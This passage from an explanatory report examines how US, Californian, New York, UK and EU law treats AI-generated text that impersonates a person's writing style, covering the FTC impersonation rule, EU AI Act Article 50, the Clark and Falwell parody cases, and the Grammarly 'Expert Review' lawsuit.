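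New York has a similar offence, and one of its best-known cases involved only text. Raphael Golb, a lawyer, sent emails in the names of scholars who disagreed with his father about the Dead Sea Scrolls. In some, a professor seemed to admit to plagiarism. Golb called the emails parody, but New York's highest court upheld several of his convictions for criminal impersonation in 2014. A federal court later overturned some of those convictions.

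These laws help only if the police can find the sender, who may be in another country.

### The FTC's impersonation rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has had a rule against impersonation since 1 April 2024. The final rule (Federal Register, 2024) covers people who pose as a government body, a business, or one of their officials or agents. An email to an accounts department in the name of the company's chief executive would break the rule, but Ruth's email to her friend would not, because its sender poses as a private person.

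The FTC proposed an extension to individuals on the day it published its impersonation rule. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would ban people from "materially and falsely" posing as an individual in commerce, directly or by implication. One of its examples is creating an email address in someone else's name. The proposal does not mention style, though "by implication" might cover an unsigned email that the recipient believes is from a friend because it sounds like her. The ban would also cover posing as an invented person, such as the imaginary lovers in many romance scams.

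The FTC Act already prohibits deceptive impersonation of individuals, so the extension would change only how the FTC can enforce that ban. Without a rule, the agency normally has to win a case before its own administrative judge, get through any appeal and then sue in federal court before victims can get their money back. The extension would let it go straight to federal court and also seek civil penalties for a first offence. Americans reported about 153,000 cases of impersonation of friends and relatives from 2019 to 2023, with losses of $339 million, or roughly $2,200 per case.

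The FTC also proposed to hold suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation. This could have affected a company that sold style-imitation models to fraudsters. Technology trade groups objected that it would discourage useful tools that criminals might misuse. The FTC set the supplier proposal aside in December 2024, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2024). The extension to individuals was less controversial, and even the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed supplier liability, supported it.

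The FTC held a hearing on the extension in January 2025 but does not seem to have adopted it. When the FTC (2026) requested comments on the rule in September, the rule's title still named only government and businesses, and the agency asked about online platforms that promote impersonation scams. A new ban also seems unlikely soon, since the FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) puts enforcing existing laws ahead of making rules.

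The existing rule has had some effect. The FTC says it has won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule began, Newsroom America reported in October 2026. That is small compared with the $3.5 billion people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone (FTC, 2026).

### Deepfake laws that leave out text

The proposed NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would give everyone a right to control digital replicas of themselves. The bill defines a replica as a highly realistic computer-generated representation of a person's voice or visual likeness. Ruth could not use the bill against the email, the joke or the opinion piece, because all three are text. If the fraudster used a clone of her voice to read the same words in a voicemail, the bill could apply.

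California's AI Transparency Act has a similar limit. It requires large AI companies to offer a free tool that recognises their own models' output, but the enacted version names only images, video and audio. Iofinova and colleagues thought the Act covered text indirectly, so the omission of text makes their argument stronger. They also cite AB 2602, a Californian law on contracts for digital replicas, which covers voice and likeness but not writing style.

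### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also limits its definition of a deepfake to images, audio and video. But Article 50, which sets the Act's transparency duties, has two provisions that cover text.

| | Marking, Article 50(2) | Disclosure, Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The provider of the AI system | Whoever uses the system, except for personal, non-professional purposes |
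| Which text | Generated text of any kind | Text published to inform the public on matters of public interest |
| What they must do | Mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, as far as this is technically feasible | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text |
| Main exceptions | Help with standard editing; output that doesn't substantially change what the user put in | Text that has had human review or editorial control, if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it |

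Both duties also exempt uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The disclosure duty is broader for deepfakes because it applies whether or not the content is meant to inform the public. If a deepfake is evidently satirical or fictional, its maker still has to disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment in the Digital Omnibus package gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

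Article 50 of the Act requires people to disclose the use of AI, regardless of whose style the text is in. It does not prohibit imitating a style, so Iofinova and colleagues are wrong that the Act prohibits copying someone's writing style only in text meant to inform the public. A website could comply by labelling the opinion piece "AI-generated" and leaving Ruth's name on it, and readers might conclude that she had used a chatbot to write it. If an editor had checked the piece and the site took editorial responsibility, the site wouldn't need to label it.

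The joke probably needs no label either, because it is meant to amuse people rather than inform them. The sender of the email does not have to disclose anything, because a private request for a loan is not published. The company whose model wrote the email would have to mark the text, but the mark would help the friend only if it survived any rewording and her email program checked for it. Article 50 of the Act also applies to open-source systems, but someone who runs a model at home may be able to switch the marking off.

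### When a joke or an article misleads readers

The joke and the opinion piece are unlikely to count as fraud, because neither website is trying to trick readers into giving it money. Ruth would have to rely on other laws, and her chances would depend mostly on whether readers believed she wrote the text.

Two court cases show how much it can matter whether a text would mislead readers. In 1983 the American magazine *Hustler* printed an obscene, invented interview with the preacher Jerry Falwell, with a small note calling it a parody. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that Falwell could not recover damages for emotional distress, since nobody could reasonably have taken the interview as fact. In London, the *Evening Standard* published spoof diaries of the politician Alan Clark, who was well known for his real ones. The text named the journalist who had written them, but Clark's name and photograph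 were at the top. In 1998 the High Court found that a substantial number of readers would think Clark was the author, and ruled in his favour.

Clark's case is the closest to Ruth's, and it weakens the claim that the law doesn't cover textual impersonation. He relied partly on a British copyright provision that gives people the right not to be falsely named as the author of a work. Ruth could use the same provision against the news website, and perhaps against the humour website if its readers believed she wrote the piece. It probably would not help with the email, because the sender did not publish it. American law has no direct equivalent, though Ruth might be able to sue for defamation if the article damaged her reputation.

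The headings and photograph in the *Evening Standard* seem to have misled readers more than the imitation of Clark's style did. An equally good parody under the journalist's own name would probably have been lawful.

### Why nobody owns a writing style

Copyright protects particular works, such as Ruth's columns, but generally not the style she writes them in. Other writers may use short sentences, dry jokes and frequent semicolons, even if they learned them from her. This lets writers learn by imitation, as most do, and avoids disputes over who first used a common technique. In a 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office recommended a new federal law to protect people against them, but advised against extending that protection to artistic style.

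But an imitation that reuses substantial passages from Ruth's emails may infringe copyright, which can protect private emails too. Models sometimes copy passages this way, as Gemini did in the Amazon test. Whether a company may train a model on someone's writing without permission is a separate question about copying the training texts.

The right of publicity, which exists in many American states, protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their identity. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview from the law firm Wiley, says the right can cover name, likeness, voice and "other identifying attributes". In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her voice. Courts do not seem to have extended this protection to prose style alone. A famous novelist could argue that a distinctive style identifies its author as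 clearly as a voice does, but the argument would be difficult for anyone whose writing few people would recognise without a name.

A legal claim is much stronger when the text uses the person's name, as shown by the dispute over "Expert Review", a feature of Superhuman's writing assistant Grammarly. Schneider reports in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that, for $12 a month, customers could upload their writing and get AI-generated feedback under the names of real people who had not agreed to this, including Stephen King and Neil deGrasse Tyson. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* adds that the feedback was "inspired" by living and dead experts, including little-known academics.

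Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist whose name appeared in the feature, filed a class action against Superhuman on 11 March 2026. She seeks more than $5 million under New York and Californian law. Grammarly disabled the feature the same day, and the company's chief executive promised to "reimagine" it and give experts more control, according to Claim Depot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists names without consent*. Angwin also warned that users might blame her for bad advice she never gave, FindLaw reports.

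The complaint alleges that Grammarly used the experts' published work to produce the advice, but its legal claims are mainly about the commercial use of their names. King would have had a much weaker case if Grammarly had attributed the same feedback to an anonymous "horror novelist". The lawsuit is therefore unlikely to settle whether anyone can own a writing style.

### Whether text impersonation needs its own law

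The best argument for a specific law against impersonation concerns malicious messages that don't ask for money. Iofinova and colleagues give the example of an acquaintance who writes a false confession of theft in the victim's name and sends it to the victim's friend. Fraud law may not apply, since the sender wants to embarrass the victim rather than obtain money. The victim could perhaps sue for defamation, but this is slow and expensive. California's offence covers impersonation meant to harm someone, and New York's covers impersonation with intent to injure. In places without such a law, the victim may have little practical help.

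A law against imitating someone's style would be a poor way to fill this gap, because it would also affect many honest writers. Parodists imitate public figures, novelists invent letters by real people, and speechwriters are paid to sound like politicians. A manager may want an assistant, human or AI, to answer emails in her style. An exception for consent would protect the speechwriter and the assistant, but not the parodist, whose target will often refuse. Even with an exception for parody, the law could discourage people from publishing jokes they feared having to defend in court.

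Such a law would also be hard to apply. A court would have to decide how similar two styles must be, but experts can disagree about this and verification programs make mistakes. Establishing whose name was on an email is much easier. The law would also miss the many impersonators who don't imitate anyone's style.

Labelling duties avoid some of these problems because they restrict neither parody nor style. But they depend on honesty, as universities' AI declarations do, and a fraudster will not add a label that gives the fraud away. People who get used to seeing labels might also trust an unlabelled fake more. Marking by AI companies is more promising because it doesn't need the fraudster's cooperation, but it is easy to evade.

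California's impersonation offence is a better model for a new law. It covers people who impersonate someone without consent and with intent to harm, and it applies equally to those who type the message by hand. Legislators elsewhere could adopt a similar offence and give the impersonated person a quick way to have false messages removed. The FTC's extension to individuals would also be useful, mainly by making it easier to recover money for people like Ruth's friend. Neither measure would need to mention writing style, but both would still depend on finding the impostor, or at least the money.
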